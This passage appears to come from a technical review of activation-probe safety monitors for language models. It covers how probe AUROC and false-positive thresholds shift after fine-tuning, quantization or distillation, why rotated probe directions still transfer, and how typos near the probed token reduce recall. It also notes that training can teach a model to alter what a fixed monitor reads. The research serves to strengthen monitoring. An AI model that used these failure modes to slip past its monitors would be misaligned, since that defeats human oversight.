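The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons that started from base models, but in only two of nine that mostly involved updates to chat models. The two groups also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

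To restore the monitor's false-positive rate, the developer runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and chooses a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This takes little work and no new labels, because the developer already used such prompts to set the original threshold. In the nine comparisons that started from base models, the new threshold brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

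Resetting the threshold can't recover any separation that the update removed. For the Mistral-7B probe in the table, resetting it reduced recall to 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic. If they were all short, for instance, the new threshold might still fail on long prompts, which caused problems for some of the Gemini probes.

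### When an update also damages the ranking

Some probes lose AUROC when the model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested fixed probes for four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, on updated versions of two models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method.

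How often probes had drops this large also depended on what they detected. Across all updates, drops this large occurred in 57% of tests for probes that detected personal information, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished requests a model should refuse from harmless ones that sound similar. The refusal probes held up well even after fine-tuning on safety data, so changing a behavior doesn't necessarily disable the probe related to it.

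Duan's results probably differ from Shire and Kim's partly because the probes used different tokens and layers. Duan used a single token at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim averaged over tokens at the layer where their probe had worked best. Shire and Kim also found larger drops in AUROC, of up to 0.11, at other layers.

In Duan's tests, new probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there. The old probes could also be repaired without labels by running the same prompts through both models, learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

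A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. This standard was lenient, and it did not cover the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried this kind of map, AUROC held up but the false-positive rate often remained well off target. With one version of the map, the rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every comparison. A developer who uses such a map should therefore reset the threshold afterward.

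Training can also teach a model to change what a fixed monitor reads, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes.

### Why a probe can survive a rotation

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether a probe fails when an update rotates the direction it was meant to detect. The tests used four base models, each with a chat version and a distilled version, which another developer had trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The probes learned to separate unsafe prompts from safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", that use the same alarming words.

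The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors. But when Tsatsos applied the base models' probes unchanged to the successors, AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set of prompts that the probes had not been trained on, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A rotation of this size lowers the probe's accuracy only modestly. If both groups of scores follow bell curves and the only change is that the direction turns by 31 degrees, the probe keeps cos 31°, or 86%, of the separation between them. An AUROC of 0.90 would then fall to about 0.86.

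The loss is smaller still if the change happens in dimensions that the probe ignores. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0), and unsafe prompts differ from safe ones by (1, 0) in the base model and by (1, 0.6) in its successor. The direction has turned by 31 degrees, but the average scores of the two groups are still 1 apart. Consistent with this, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the new probes' separation on the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone.

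The size of the rotation is therefore a poor test of whether a probe needs replacing, just as the ordinary cosine between deception probes was a poor predictor of how well they transferred. It is better to measure the probe's performance on the new model directly and recheck its threshold. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones.

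### Ordinary typos

A monitor's accuracy can change even when the model, the persona and the meaning of the request stay the same. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from a single token at the end of the user's message to Llama-3.1-8B. They then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each message, such as a mistyped letter, a misplaced capital or a full stop instead of a question mark.

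At a 1% false-positive rate, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. The two groups' scores moved closer together, and resetting the threshold can't restore that separation. The failures after model updates, by contrast, came from a misplaced threshold. Near the top of its range, AUROC changes little even when the groups move noticeably closer. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spreads, these AUROCs would correspond to averages 4.1 and 3.4 standard deviations apart, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from 96% to 87%, close to the measured drop.

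The position of the errors matters more than their number. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of the effect remained about ten tokens later. Most of the errors in this test were near the end of the message, where the probe reads, so the test was harsher than one with randomly placed typos. A small neural network that read the same token lost as much recall as the linear probe. Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a percentage point.

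A developer who wants the probe to read only one token can place that token away from the typos. David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, retrained the probe to read the end of that text, and discarded the text before the model replied. Typos then reduced recall by only 0.6 points.

Reading every token doesn't always help. When every second word contained a typo, a probe that averaged over the message lost 16.8 points of recall, compared with 6.9 for the original single-token probe. Probes that gave more weight to the most informative tokens lost about 4 points.

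Unfamiliar data was a bigger problem for the probes than typos. AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 when the researchers tested the probes, without adding typos, on whole datasets left out of training.
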